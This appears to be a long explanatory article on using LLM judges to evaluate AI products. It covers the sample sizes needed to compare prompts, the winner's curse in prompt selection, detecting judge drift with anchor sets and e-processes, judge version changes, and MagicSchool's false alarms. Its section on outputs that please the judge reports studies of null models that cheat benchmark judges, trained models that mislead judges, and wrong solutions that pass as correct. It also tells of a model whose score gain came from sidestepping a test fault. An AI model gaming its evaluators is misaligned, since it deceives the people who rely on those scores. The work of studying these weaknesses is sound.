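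For pass/fail verdicts, only questions on which the verdict changes affect the difference. Let d be the share of such questions and δ the difference in pass rates. To detect a difference of δ 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

If 10% of verdicts change and the new version is 3 points better, the shop needs about 860 questions (7.85 × 0.0991 / 0.0009), using the same questions for both versions. If it used different questions for each version, with raw pass rates of 78% and 81%, it would need about 2,800 per version.

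A difference of 3 points can matter in practice. Anthropic found a drop of that size in its coding agent, Claude Code. The table shows the smallest difference a team could reliably detect if 10% of verdicts change. The last column assumes a judge with a J of 0.6 whose error rates are the same on both versions.

| Questions | Difference in raw pass rate | Difference in true pass rate |
|---|---|---|
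| 150 | 7 points | 12 points |
| 300 | 5 points | 8 points |
| 860 | 3 points | 5 points |
| 2,400 | 1.8 points | 3 points |

A suite like Dropbox's, with 150 questions, would detect a 3-point change in the raw rate only about one time in five. In a typical run, ten verdicts might change from fail to pass and five from pass to fail. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur 30% of the time. A suite this size is large enough to catch a broken prompt but too small to rank two good ones. That may be acceptable when the prompts are close in quality, because choosing the worse one then does little harm.

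*evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of many models. It found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

A team that can't write more questions can collect several answers to each one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the variation in a model's own answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, which uses 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature of the system under test to get steadier answers, because this changes the system's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

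Related questions also make a suite less informative than its size suggests, because five wordings of the headphone question don't provide five independent pieces of evidence. On one reading benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the usual one, which treats every question as independent. The team should group related questions when it calculates the standard error.

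Paired comparison also depends on the judge noticing differences between two answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that ordinary agreement figures can hide a judge's weakness at this. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising which prompts tended to get good answers. When GPT-5 picked the best of the four, it got only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

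GPT-5 also gave the same score to two answers in about two-thirds of pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked it to compare the answers directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Some of the pairs were very easy, which inflates both shares, but both methods used the same pairs. This is a good reason to use pairwise verdicts when choosing between prompts, provided the team randomises the order of the answers.

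### Keeping the best of many prompts

Teams often try many prompts and keep the top scorer. Suppose the shop tests 20 rewrites on 150 questions, every rewrite is exactly as good as the current prompt, and any two prompts get different verdicts on 10% of questions. The top-scoring rewrite will beat the current prompt by about 3.4 points on average through luck alone, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

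Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. They also tested the results on 600 questions not used for selection. When the selection set had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

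They found the same problem in GEPA, a tool that improves prompts automatically by analysing their failures. With 16 questions for choosing between prompts, the gains were:

| Task | Gain on the selection questions | Gain on the 600 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Classifying banking requests | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Maths word problems | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

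Another of their experiments started from instructions that already worked well, which is probably closer to the situation of a team with a decent prompt. With 16 selection questions, the apparent gains on the two classification tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other. With 256 questions, the apparent gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

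Hu and Tang used tasks with exact right answers and no LLM judge, so their results reflect only the luck of selection. Adding questions reduces that luck but not a judge's bias. If five of the shop's 20 equally good rewrites are persuasive in the way prompt B is, those five have a 4-point advantage on a suite of any size, and a larger suite makes it more certain that one of them will win.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) compares two searches for the best of 20 prompts, one using an LLM judge and the other a perfect judge. With the perfect judge, the search found the best prompt by the fourth round. With the LLM judge, it reached the second-best prompt on one task, but on another, about geometric shapes, its choice stayed between about sixth and eighth place.

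### Outputs that please the judge

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed how far a judge's score can depart from quality. It tested "null models" that returned the same text whatever the question. With GPT-4 as the judge, the best one had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, higher than any real model then on the leaderboard. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, another pairwise benchmark, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Simple appeals for a high score won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful text was designed to deceive the judge, and a product team is unlikely to write something like it by accident.

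More recent experiments show that ordinary optimisation can also produce outputs that exploit a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to get high scores from a judge that reasons before scoring. The model then won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which it had not been trained against. It won because its outputs misled the judges, not because its writing was better.

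Training changes a model far more than editing a prompt does. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to prompt selection because it involves no training. A small model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself, and hidden tests showed which solutions worked. Without selection, the judge passed about 47% of solutions, and 27% worked. When the judge chose the best of the 16, it passed about 88% of its choices, but only 29% worked. Choosing one prompt for every question is weaker selection than choosing an answer to each, so the effect should be smaller for a product team comparing prompts.

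The possible damage also depends on how good the outputs already are. Zhou shows that the raw pass rate can't exceed the true rate by more than the share of wrong answers. For a shop with a true pass rate of 80%, that limit is 20 points, which is still more than enough for the worse prompt to get the higher raw pass rate.

Outputs that exploit a judge can look normal. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), models trained against maths judges exploited them with wrong solutions that looked ordinary. Someone who skims the winning prompt's replies for strange text could miss the problem.

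### Checking the winner

The first remedy is to score the winner and the current prompt on questions that weren't used to select the winner. Hu and Tang found that 64 such questions removed the exaggeration on average, but individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points. They estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. They also tested a rule that chose a candidate on half of the questions and accepted it only if it won on the other half. This didn't produce better prompts than keeping the top scorer, perhaps because each decision used fewer questions. New questions give the shop a less exaggerated estimate of its gain, but not necessarily a better prompt. They also don't remove the judge's bias.

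A second judge can expose a bias that it doesn't share with the first. If the two disagree about the winner, the team has good reason to investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence, because judges often make the same mistakes. In Fiedler's biology test, both judges favoured the wrong model, even though one judge came from the same family as the better model. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge. In one of Zhou's experiments, a model was trained against its own verdicts. A panel of three judges from different families accepted its wrong maths answers 55% of the time, even though all three had to agree.

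Changing the judge's procedure helped more. Zhou had a judge write its own answer before assessing the one it was grading, and the share of wrong maths answers it passed fell from 72% to about 1%. On the programming problems, this reduced the exaggeration for larger judges but slightly increased it for the smallest, which usually got the answer wrong itself. The shop's judge could work out the refund terms from the policy page before comparing them with the reply. Zhou's method needs a definite answer to compare, so it wouldn't help much with tone.

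People should also read the winner's outputs. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case in which a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on data-analysis tasks. Before reporting the gain, the Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra read the transcripts. The newer model was limiting the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the test software. After he fixed the fault, much of the gain disappeared.

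If 10% of verdicts change between two versions in a suite of 150 questions, managers could start by reviewing the 15 questions that produced the score difference. They also need to review a random sample of the others, because the judge may pass both a correct reply from prompt A and a wrong but persuasive one from prompt B, and that question would not be among the 15.

For an important choice, the managers can grade both prompts' replies themselves, without knowing which prompt produced which reply. If they did this for 200 questions and gave the two replies different verdicts on 10% of them, the margin on the difference between the prompts would be about ±4 points. In the persuasive-prose example, using 200 labels per prompt to correct each prompt's judge score separately with Rogan–Gladen would give a margin of about ±18 points. Once the shop has labels for both versions, comparing them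 directly is much better than using them to correct the judge's scores.

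## Drift alerts and telling a changed product from a changed judge

When a live score falls, a team often doesn't know what changed, as it would when comparing two prompts before release. The product may have got worse, customers may be asking harder questions, or the judge may be scoring differently. The team can check the judge by having it rescore old, unaltered outputs. In simulations, this check usually identified a changed judge, but it needed about 200 labelled outputs and frequent rescoring. The monitoring system that used it still missed some real faults in the product.

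### The ChatGPT dispute of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, each version attempted 50 easy programming problems, and an automatic checker ran the answers exactly as the model wrote them. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%. It also got worse at saying whether a number was prime. Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had lost ability.

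In a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour. The June version had begun to add formatting marks around its code for display in a chat window, and the checker couldn't run the code with those marks in it. Nobody had checked whether the code itself was right. In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, and GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

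The first version of the paper also tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 non-prime numbers and concluded that every version was guessing. GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June. Chen and colleagues then used an even mix of prime and non-prime numbers, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The results probably conflict because the two teams chose different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, but more than nine in ten non-prime numbers in the range tested have one. The March version could apparently spot an easy factor such as 2 or 5, and guessed when it didn't find one.

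Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a change in behaviour can break a product. An app that ran GPT-4's code directly would have stopped working in June, even if the code itself was good, so a drift alert would have been justified. But an engineer who took the 10% to mean that the model had become less capable might have replaced it, when a line of code to strip the marks would have fixed the fault.

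### What can move a live score

Suppose the headphone shop's live pass rate falls from 78% to about 73%. The assistant may have got worse because somebody edited its prompt or because the hosting company updated the model, which it can do without changing the model's name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

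The pass rate may also fall because customers' questions have changed. If the judge passes 60% of replies about returns and 82.5% of all others, and returns make up 20% of questions, the overall pass rate is 78%. If returns rise to 40% of questions in January, the pass rate falls to 73.5%, even though the assistant answers each kind of question as well as before.

The judge model can also change without any action by the shop. Google Cloud offers model names that automatically point to the newest stable version, so if the shop uses such a name for its judge, the judge changes whenever Google releases a new stable version. Editing the judge's prompt can have the same effect.

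Finally, the software that reads the verdicts can alter the score. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found an example in their own experiment on debates between judges. When their software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. They hadn't logged how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the change in the results came from the debate.

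System drift is a change in the quality of the outputs, whether it comes from the product or from harder questions. Judge drift is a change in how the judge scores the same outputs. The shop can usually tell them apart by looking at three scores:

| Cause | Overall live score | Live score within each topic | Score on old, unaltered outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product gets worse | Falls | Falls in affected topics | Steady |
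| More questions on hard topics | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| Judge gets stricter | Falls | Falls | Falls |

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Each time the shop runs a statistical test at the usual 5% level, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If it tests each week's scores against its baseline, it runs 52 tests a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

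Many dashboards check far more often, retesting a rolling average of recent items each time a new one arrives. Successive averages share most of their items, so each new test adds less risk of a false alert than an independent one would. But with so many tests, chance is likely to push one of the averages past the limit. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes the same problem in A/B tests. Someone who keeps collecting data and stops at the first significant result is certain to get one eventually, even if the two versions are identical. The paper shows a commercial dashboard where a version compared with itself crossed the 95% line.

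The shop could use a stricter limit. To keep the chance of a false alarm over a year near 5%, each weekly test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. With 100 replies a week, the alert would go off only when the pass rate fell to about 65%. The judge's pass rate moves by only 60% of any true change, so quality would have to fall by more than 20 points to trigger the alert. A lasting fall of 10 points would typically go unnoticed for months, because each test uses only that week's replies.

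### A bet against "nothing has changed"

An e-process accumulates evidence over time and stays valid however often the team checks it. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains the idea with a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and no strategy can reliably make money. If it is false, a gambler who bets sensibly tends to get richer, so the gambler's money measures the evidence of a change.

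For the shop, the money after each verdict could be

new money = old money × [1 + λ × (0.78 − x)]

Here x is 1 if the judge passes the reply and 0 if the judge fails it, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the verdict. If λ is 0.5, each pass multiplies the gambler's money by 0.89 and each fail multiplies it by 1.39. At the usual pass rate of 78%, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.78 × 0.89 + 0.22 × 1.39), so the bet is fair.

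If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's $1 ever grows to $20 is at most one in 20, however long the betting lasts. This follows from a theorem called Ville's inequality. The shop can therefore check after every reply and call an engineer if the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor.

The alarm goes off sooner when the pass rate falls further. $1 grows to $20 after roughly 50 replies if the pass rate drops to 60%, but this takes about 1,200 replies if it drops only to 75%, even with the best choice of λ. A gambler who keeps making large bets while nothing is changing will also lose most of the money and need longer to win it back. Practical versions therefore base each bet on the results so far.

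### A monitor that also watches the judge

In *Who Drifted*, Li uses e-processes to monitor both live traffic and the judge. A cheap judge scores every live item, and a strong judge scores a random sample (30% of items in the main configuration) at eight times the cost per call. Li then uses prediction-powered inference to correct the cheap judge's scores with the strong judge's.

Each topic has its own e-process for each criterion in the rubric. With six topics and five criteria, this makes 30 separate bets, which are more likely to produce a false alarm than a single bet. Li therefore raises the alarm level for each bet from $10 to $300, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 10%. Monitoring the topics separately matters because a fault in one barely moves the overall average. When Li pooled the topics, the monitor never detected a mild fault in one of them.

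The monitor checks the judge separately, using an anchor set of 200 old outputs with frozen human labels. After every fifth live item, the current strong judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. A second group of e-processes tests whether the gap between the judge's score and the human label has grown or shrunk since the start. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so a change in the gap must come from the judge.

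A stricter judge lowers live scores as well as anchor scores, and the live alarm may go off first. Li therefore adds a guard window, a number of live items that the monitor waits for after a live alarm before it blames the product. The rule gives one of three verdicts:

- "Judge", if the anchor alarm goes off before the live alarm, or within the guard window after it.
- "System", if the live alarm goes off and the guard window ends without an anchor alarm.
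- "None", if neither alarm goes off.

If both the product and the judge have changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because the live scores are unreliable until the team recalibrates the judge.

### How well it worked in simulation

Li tested the monitor on two public datasets with human ratings: HelpSteer2 (replies from chat assistants) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300. Li ran each setting 60 times with different random draws.

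Two of the judge changes used real judges. In one, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. In the other, the model stayed the same but a new prompt told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered nearly all scores, by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR. Li also tried an artificial drop of 0.25. To simulate a worse product, Li replaced replies in one topic with poor ones that the cheap judge had overrated.

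Li also ran the usual rolling test on the anchor scores, at the 5% level. Where nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm in 75% of HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of TL;DR streams, although each stream had only 240 anchor scores. The anchor e-processes gave false alarms in about 3% of the same streams.

The e-processes needed many anchors to detect the small shift from the new Gemini model:

| Anchors | Rescoring | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
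|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 live items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | One per 8 live items | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | One per 5 live items | 100% | 83% |

An older drift test called Page–Hinkley, which Li tuned to give few false alarms, caught the same shift only 8% of the time on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

Even with 200 anchors, the alarm typically came about 500 live items after the change. By then the judge had rescored only about 100 anchors, so most of the delay came from the rescoring schedule. A team could instead rescore all 200 anchors every night, which would cost about 31 cents a night with the strong judge at Li's prices.

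The stricter prompt was a harder test of the verdict rule, because it lowered the live scores too. The table shows how often the monitor wrongly gave the verdict "system" in 120 streams with this prompt:

| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

The rule did better on TL;DR because the prompt lowered scores more there, which set off the anchor alarm sooner. In half of these streams the product had also got worse, but Li still counts "judge" as the right verdict. In those cases, a team that acted on the verdict alone would leave the worse product in service, so it has to check the product again after recalibrating the judge.

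With too few anchors, a monitor can mistake a changed judge for a changed product, which can be worse than a slow alarm. With 50 anchors, one rescoring per 20 live items and the artificial drop of 0.25, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 98 of 120 streams on HelpSteer2 and 112 on TL;DR. Scoring more live items with the strong judge made such mistakes more common, because the live alarm then went off earlier. A team that improves its live monitoring may therefore need to rescore anchors more often.

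The monitor was less reliable at finding faults in the product. When only the product got worse, the monitor gave no alarm in 17 of 60 streams on HelpSteer2 and 2 of 60 on TL;DR. Detection also depended on where the fault was. It ranged from 0% to 100% across HelpSteer2's topics and criteria, and was close to zero for every criterion on maths replies.

The main configuration cost about 64% as much as running the strong judge on every item. A cheaper configuration cost 21% as much but missed 95% of the product faults on HelpSteer2, compared with 2% for the strong judge on every item. At Li's prices, the strong judge costs $1.56 per thousand items, so the main configuration saves about 56 cents per thousand. That saving matters for a company with hundreds of millions of replies, but the headphone shop would do better to use the strong judge on every reply and catch more faults.

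### What steady anchors can't rule out

All of this evidence comes from changes that Li inserted into recorded scores. Each change was sudden, and the product faults were ones that the cheap judge was known to miss. Drift in a real product may build up slowly or affect several topics at once. The new Gemini judge was also a smaller model from a different tier, so the shift it caused may not resemble one caused by a provider's unannounced update. Nobody has yet reported how often this verdict rule is right in a live product.

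Anchors can also become outdated. Suppose the shop extends the return period for opened headphones from 14 days to 21. The frozen replies that promise 14 days were correct when the managers labelled them, but they are wrong under the new policy. If the judge reads the current policy page, it will start failing them, and the monitor will report judge drift although the judge hasn't changed. The shop can keep the test valid by freezing the old policy page with each anchor. But it also needs new anchors from time to time, because the judge could change on questions that the old ones don't cover.

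Li pools the anchors across topics, so the monitor may miss a judge that has changed only on, say, warranty questions. Separate e-processes for each topic would catch more of these changes, but each would have fewer anchors.

A more basic limit is that an unchanged judge may pass more wrong replies from a new prompt, as it did with prompt B. The anchors are old replies, so their scores would stay the same. Steady anchor scores show that the judge still scores old replies as it used to, but the managers have to label some new replies to find out whether it scores those correctly.

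Even a correct "system" verdict doesn't prove that the product is at fault, because customers may be asking harder questions within a topic. Monitoring each topic separately won't reveal this. Before rolling anything back, the shop could rerun its regression suite on the live version. If the score on those fixed questions hasn't fallen, the cause is more likely to be a change in the customers' questions or a fault that the suite doesn't cover.

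### Replacing a judge before its provider retires it

Teams can avoid many surprises by pinning the judge, which means calling a dated version of the model instead of a name that switches to the newest version. Pinning lets a team choose when to change judges, but only until the provider retires the pinned version. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and sometimes as little as two weeks for previews. GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, stopped working on November 30, 2026, two months after the notice.

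Requests to a retired model fail, so a team has to compare the old judge with its replacement before the shutdown date. Both companies advise customers to test replacements on their own tasks first. For a judge, the direct test is to have both versions score the same frozen outputs, so that any difference in the scores comes from the judges.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) set out to test a common belief that newer judges are stricter. They compared older and newer versions of three open models, using 348 research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of chosen examples, but not clearly stricter on the larger set of proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the larger set the same score.

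The Mistral result shows why a team shouldn't compare only the averages. Mistral Small 3.2's scores had become almost useless for choosing between proposals, but the average score had moved by about half a standard deviation, which could pass for a modest increase in leniency. Reading a few of its explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because they were still specific to each proposal.

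Zhang and Yang recommend a test of about 200 judge calls before switching, with a different response to each kind of change:

| Kind of change | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shift together | The average moves but the ranking holds | Convert the scores to the old scale |
| Ranking changes | The versions disagree more than either disagrees with itself | Rescore old outputs or keep the old judge |
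| Scores bunch together | Over half of outputs get one score, or good and bad ones score nearly alike | Don't use the new judge |

They set the exact limits after seeing much of their data, so teams should treat those limits as starting points. The limit on identical scores also doesn't suit pass/fail judges, since a healthy judge in the headphone shop passes 78% of replies. The shop should compare sensitivity and specificity instead.

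Resetting the average can't repair a changed ranking. On the larger set of proposals, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. These differences largely cancelled out in the average, and no single adjustment could correct both. The change was probably an improvement, because Gemma 4 separated sound examples from flawed ones much better. Forcing the new scores to match the old ones would lose that improvement.

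Suppose the shop's new judge still passes 144 of the 160 good replies in the calibration set, but now passes only two of the 40 bad ones instead of 12. Its raw pass rate on the same replies falls from 78% to 73%, and Youden's J rises from 0.6 to 0.85. If the shop adds five points to every new score, the scores will match the old judge's in an ordinary week, when about 80% of replies are good. But in a week when only half are good, the dashboard will show 52.5%, where the old judge would have shown 60%. An alert set at 10 points below the baseline will also become more sensitive, firing when the true share of good replies falls by about 12 points instead of about 17.

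The shop therefore has to recalculate the release threshold and the alert limits from the new judge's error rates, then restart the e-processes from a new baseline. It should avoid changing the assistant in the same week. If it rescores some of last month's replies with the new judge, the dashboard can show a continuous history.

Some disagreement between two judges is noise, so the shop should run the old judge twice as a control. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey. The March and June versions gave different answers to 27% of questions, compared with 2.8% and 7.0% when they ran the same version twice. The control matters even more with current Claude models, because Anthropic no longer lets customers change the temperature. A team that ran its old Claude judge at temperature zero can't do that with the new one, and may get less consistent verdicts.

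A larger test also narrows the margin of error. If 10% of verdicts change on 200 frozen replies, the margin on the difference is again about ±4 points. If the shop has both judges score 2,000 recent live replies, the margin shrinks to about ±1.4 points, with no new human labels needed. Scoring live replies also guards against an unrepresentative anchor set. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two judges put 12.5% of the 48 anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, but 33% of the larger set of proposals. Using the anchors to convert the scores reduced the 33% only to 19%.

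Recording where each score came from makes later changes easier to trace. Yang and colleagues recommend logging the judge's raw output, whether the software could read it, and the data the judge scored. The shop should also keep the judge's prompt in its own code. OpenAI scheduled a November 30, 2026 shutdown for its service for storing reusable prompts and for its evaluation tools, which were already read-only.

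### When the judge becomes more lenient

It is easy to notice when a judge becomes much stricter. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that an upgrade to one judge at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, cut a pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day. People may not notice when a judge becomes more lenient, because most alerts are triggered only by falling scores, and a higher score soon after a release looks like success.

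The live alarm in Li's monitor also tests only for falls in scores, so the more lenient Gemini judge couldn't set it off. Li acknowledges that this partly explains why the monitor never reported the new judge as a change in the product. Only the anchors could reveal the new judge, and with 50 anchors the monitor nearly always reported no change.

A judge that becomes more lenient can also hide a real decline in the product. Suppose an update raises the sensitivity of the shop's judge from 90% to 95% and lowers its specificity from 70% to 50%. If the assistant stayed the same, the raw pass rate would rise from 78% to 86%. But if the assistant got worse at the same time, the true pass rate could fall from 80% to 62% and the dashboard would still show 78%.

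Shifts toward leniency may be as common as shifts toward strictness. Of the two pairs of commercial models that Zhang and Yang tested, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one. Their five pairs are too few to show which direction is more common, but enough to justify testing the anchors for shifts in both directions. The shop should also rescore its anchors after any unexplained rise in scores, before crediting the latest release.

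## Field studies of judges on live traffic

A judge on live traffic produces an overall score and individual failure flags, which someone has to read. When real failures are rare, most flags can be false even if the judge is accurate. MagicSchool cut its false flags by 99% on a test set, but it doesn't know how many real failures its judges miss in live use. Few companies have published comparisons of judge scores with what users later did, and the results are mixed.

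### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a product gives 100,000 answers, and 100 of them (0.1%) are failures. The judge flags all 100, but it also flags 1% of the 99,900 good answers, or 999. Only about 9% of the 1,099 flags are real failures, although the judge's verdict is right for 99% of the answers. At five minutes a flag, an analyst would need about 92 hours to review them all and find the 100 failures.

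The precision of a flag is the share of the judge's failure flags that are real failures. If b is the share of outputs that are bad, q0 the specificity and q1 the sensitivity, then

precision = b·q0 / [b·q0 + (1 − b)(1 − q1)]

For a judge that catches every failure, this gives:

| Share of outputs that are bad | Precision if the judge flags 1% of good outputs | Precision if it flags 0.1% of good outputs |
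|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | over 99% |
| 2% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.02% | 2% | 17% |

The headphone shop's judge fails 10% of good replies, yet 28 of its 44 failure flags were real (a precision of 64%), because a fifth of the replies were bad. If only one reply in 500 contained a false promise of compensation, a separate judge that looked only for those promises would have a precision of 17%, even if it caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other replies.

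A judge's precision also falls as the product improves. If the engineers cut the failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, the same judge's precision drops from 67% to 9%.

### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool's products include lesson planners, writing feedback and chatbots for teachers and students. Rohlfs and colleagues describe 21 evaluators, each an LLM judge with a rubric for one kind of failure. Some check for serious problems, such as mishandling a student in crisis. Others check for shallow reasoning, excessive praise or text that stops mid-sentence. Their flags go to analysts, who decide whether the product needs a change. The evaluators don't block anything, because a separate system moderates conversations in real time.

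Over six months, the company's evaluators ran 2.5 million evaluations and recorded 140,000 failures, or 5.6%. A second model re-examined every failure and did not corroborate 94% of them, which left about 8,400. The second model could have been wrong, so the true share of false flags may differ from 94%. It also looked only at recorded failures, so it couldn't find failures the evaluators had missed.

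The largest false alarm came from the evaluator for factual accuracy, whose pass rate fell from 97% to 11% after a judge upgrade. The team had to spend time investigating before it confirmed that the judge had changed and the product had not. Rescoring a frozen anchor set would probably have settled the question much faster.

### Three changes to the judges

MagicSchool's first change was to require several runs of the same judge to agree. The judge reads an output up to five times with the same rubric, and the output reaches the main queue only if every run fails it. The system stops at the first run that passes the output, so most good outputs need only one call. If the runs disagree, the system records the case at a lower priority. Sixteen of the 21 evaluators use these unanimous panels of three to five runs, and the other five use a single run.

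A panel removes flags that come from random variation between runs. If a judge fails a good output on 20% of runs, and the runs are independent, five runs in a row will all fail it only 0.03% of the time. But like a majority vote, a panel doesn't remove systematic errors.

Panels also miss some real failures. If the judge catches a failure on 90% of runs, all five runs would flag it, and send it to the main queue, only 59% of the time. Requiring all five to agree has the same effect as rerunning a release gate until it passes. This may be acceptable for a queue of possible product fixes, where a recurring fault will probably turn up again. Rohlfs and colleagues warn that it would not suit moderation that protects users directly, and it would be just as risky in a release gate.

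The second change was to choose a judge model for each evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked best for many judgments about tone, writing and teaching, and GPT-5.4 for checks on structure and mathematics. The team chose the model and the number of runs together, because the best model often depended on the number of runs. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 12 of the 21 evaluators. Anthropic has since retired that model, so MagicSchool has probably had to repeat much of this work.

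The third change was to soften the rubrics so that only clear and material failures count. The team did this in three ways:

- For ten evaluators, it told the judge to pass any output where the violation was a matter of opinion.
- For six, it required the failure to dominate the response, so that one instance was not enough.
- For 11, it replaced long checklists, on which any single item could trigger a failure, with a judgment of the response as a whole.

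The sycophancy rubric shows why this mattered. The old version failed any response with three or more phrases of excessive praise in a short span, including warm feedback that told a student exactly what to improve. The new version treats the number of phrases only as supporting evidence. To fail a response, the judge must be able to quote the problem, and the praise must be clearly excessive and dominate the response.

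### What the changes achieved

The team used two synthetic test sets. The first, a benchmark of 2,482 cases covering MagicSchool's 12 most-used products, measured how often the evaluators flagged something. The second contained 570 severe failures, 12 to 79 for each evaluator. People reviewed every severe case and dropped the borderline ones. An evaluator could keep its softer rubric only if it still caught the remaining cases, and the evaluators for the most serious failures had to catch all of them.

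| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the benchmark | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among the flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision of a flag | 0.6% | 49% |
| Median share of cases an evaluator flagged | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| Lowest share of severe cases caught by any evaluator | 73% | 100% |

False flags fell from 3,978 to 45. The number of real failures rose partly because the team had also made some rubrics stricter about high-priority failures. The audit method may also explain some of the rise. People checked all 88 later flags by hand but dismissed many of the earlier 4,002 using fixed rules, which may have discarded some real failures.

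Much of the improvement in precision came from simple structural faults. All 16 flags for malformed responses and all 14 for truncated ones were real. Rohlfs and colleagues describe the 20 flags for incomplete answers as false in one place and real in another. Only the first description fits their total of 43 real flags, because 16, 14 and 20 add up to 50. About half of the ten flags for mathematical errors were real. That leaves roughly eight real failures among the 28 flags from the other 17 evaluators, which include all those for safety, tone and teaching, so the precision of this group was about 30%, compared with 49% overall.

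Precision could be much lower on live traffic than on the benchmark. The 21 evaluators gave about 52,000 verdicts on the benchmark, and 0.09% were false flags after the changes. If that rate stayed the same on live traffic but real failures were ten times rarer than on the benchmark, only about 9% of flags would be correct. The benchmark results are probably also optimistic, because the team used the same cases to choose the final settings.

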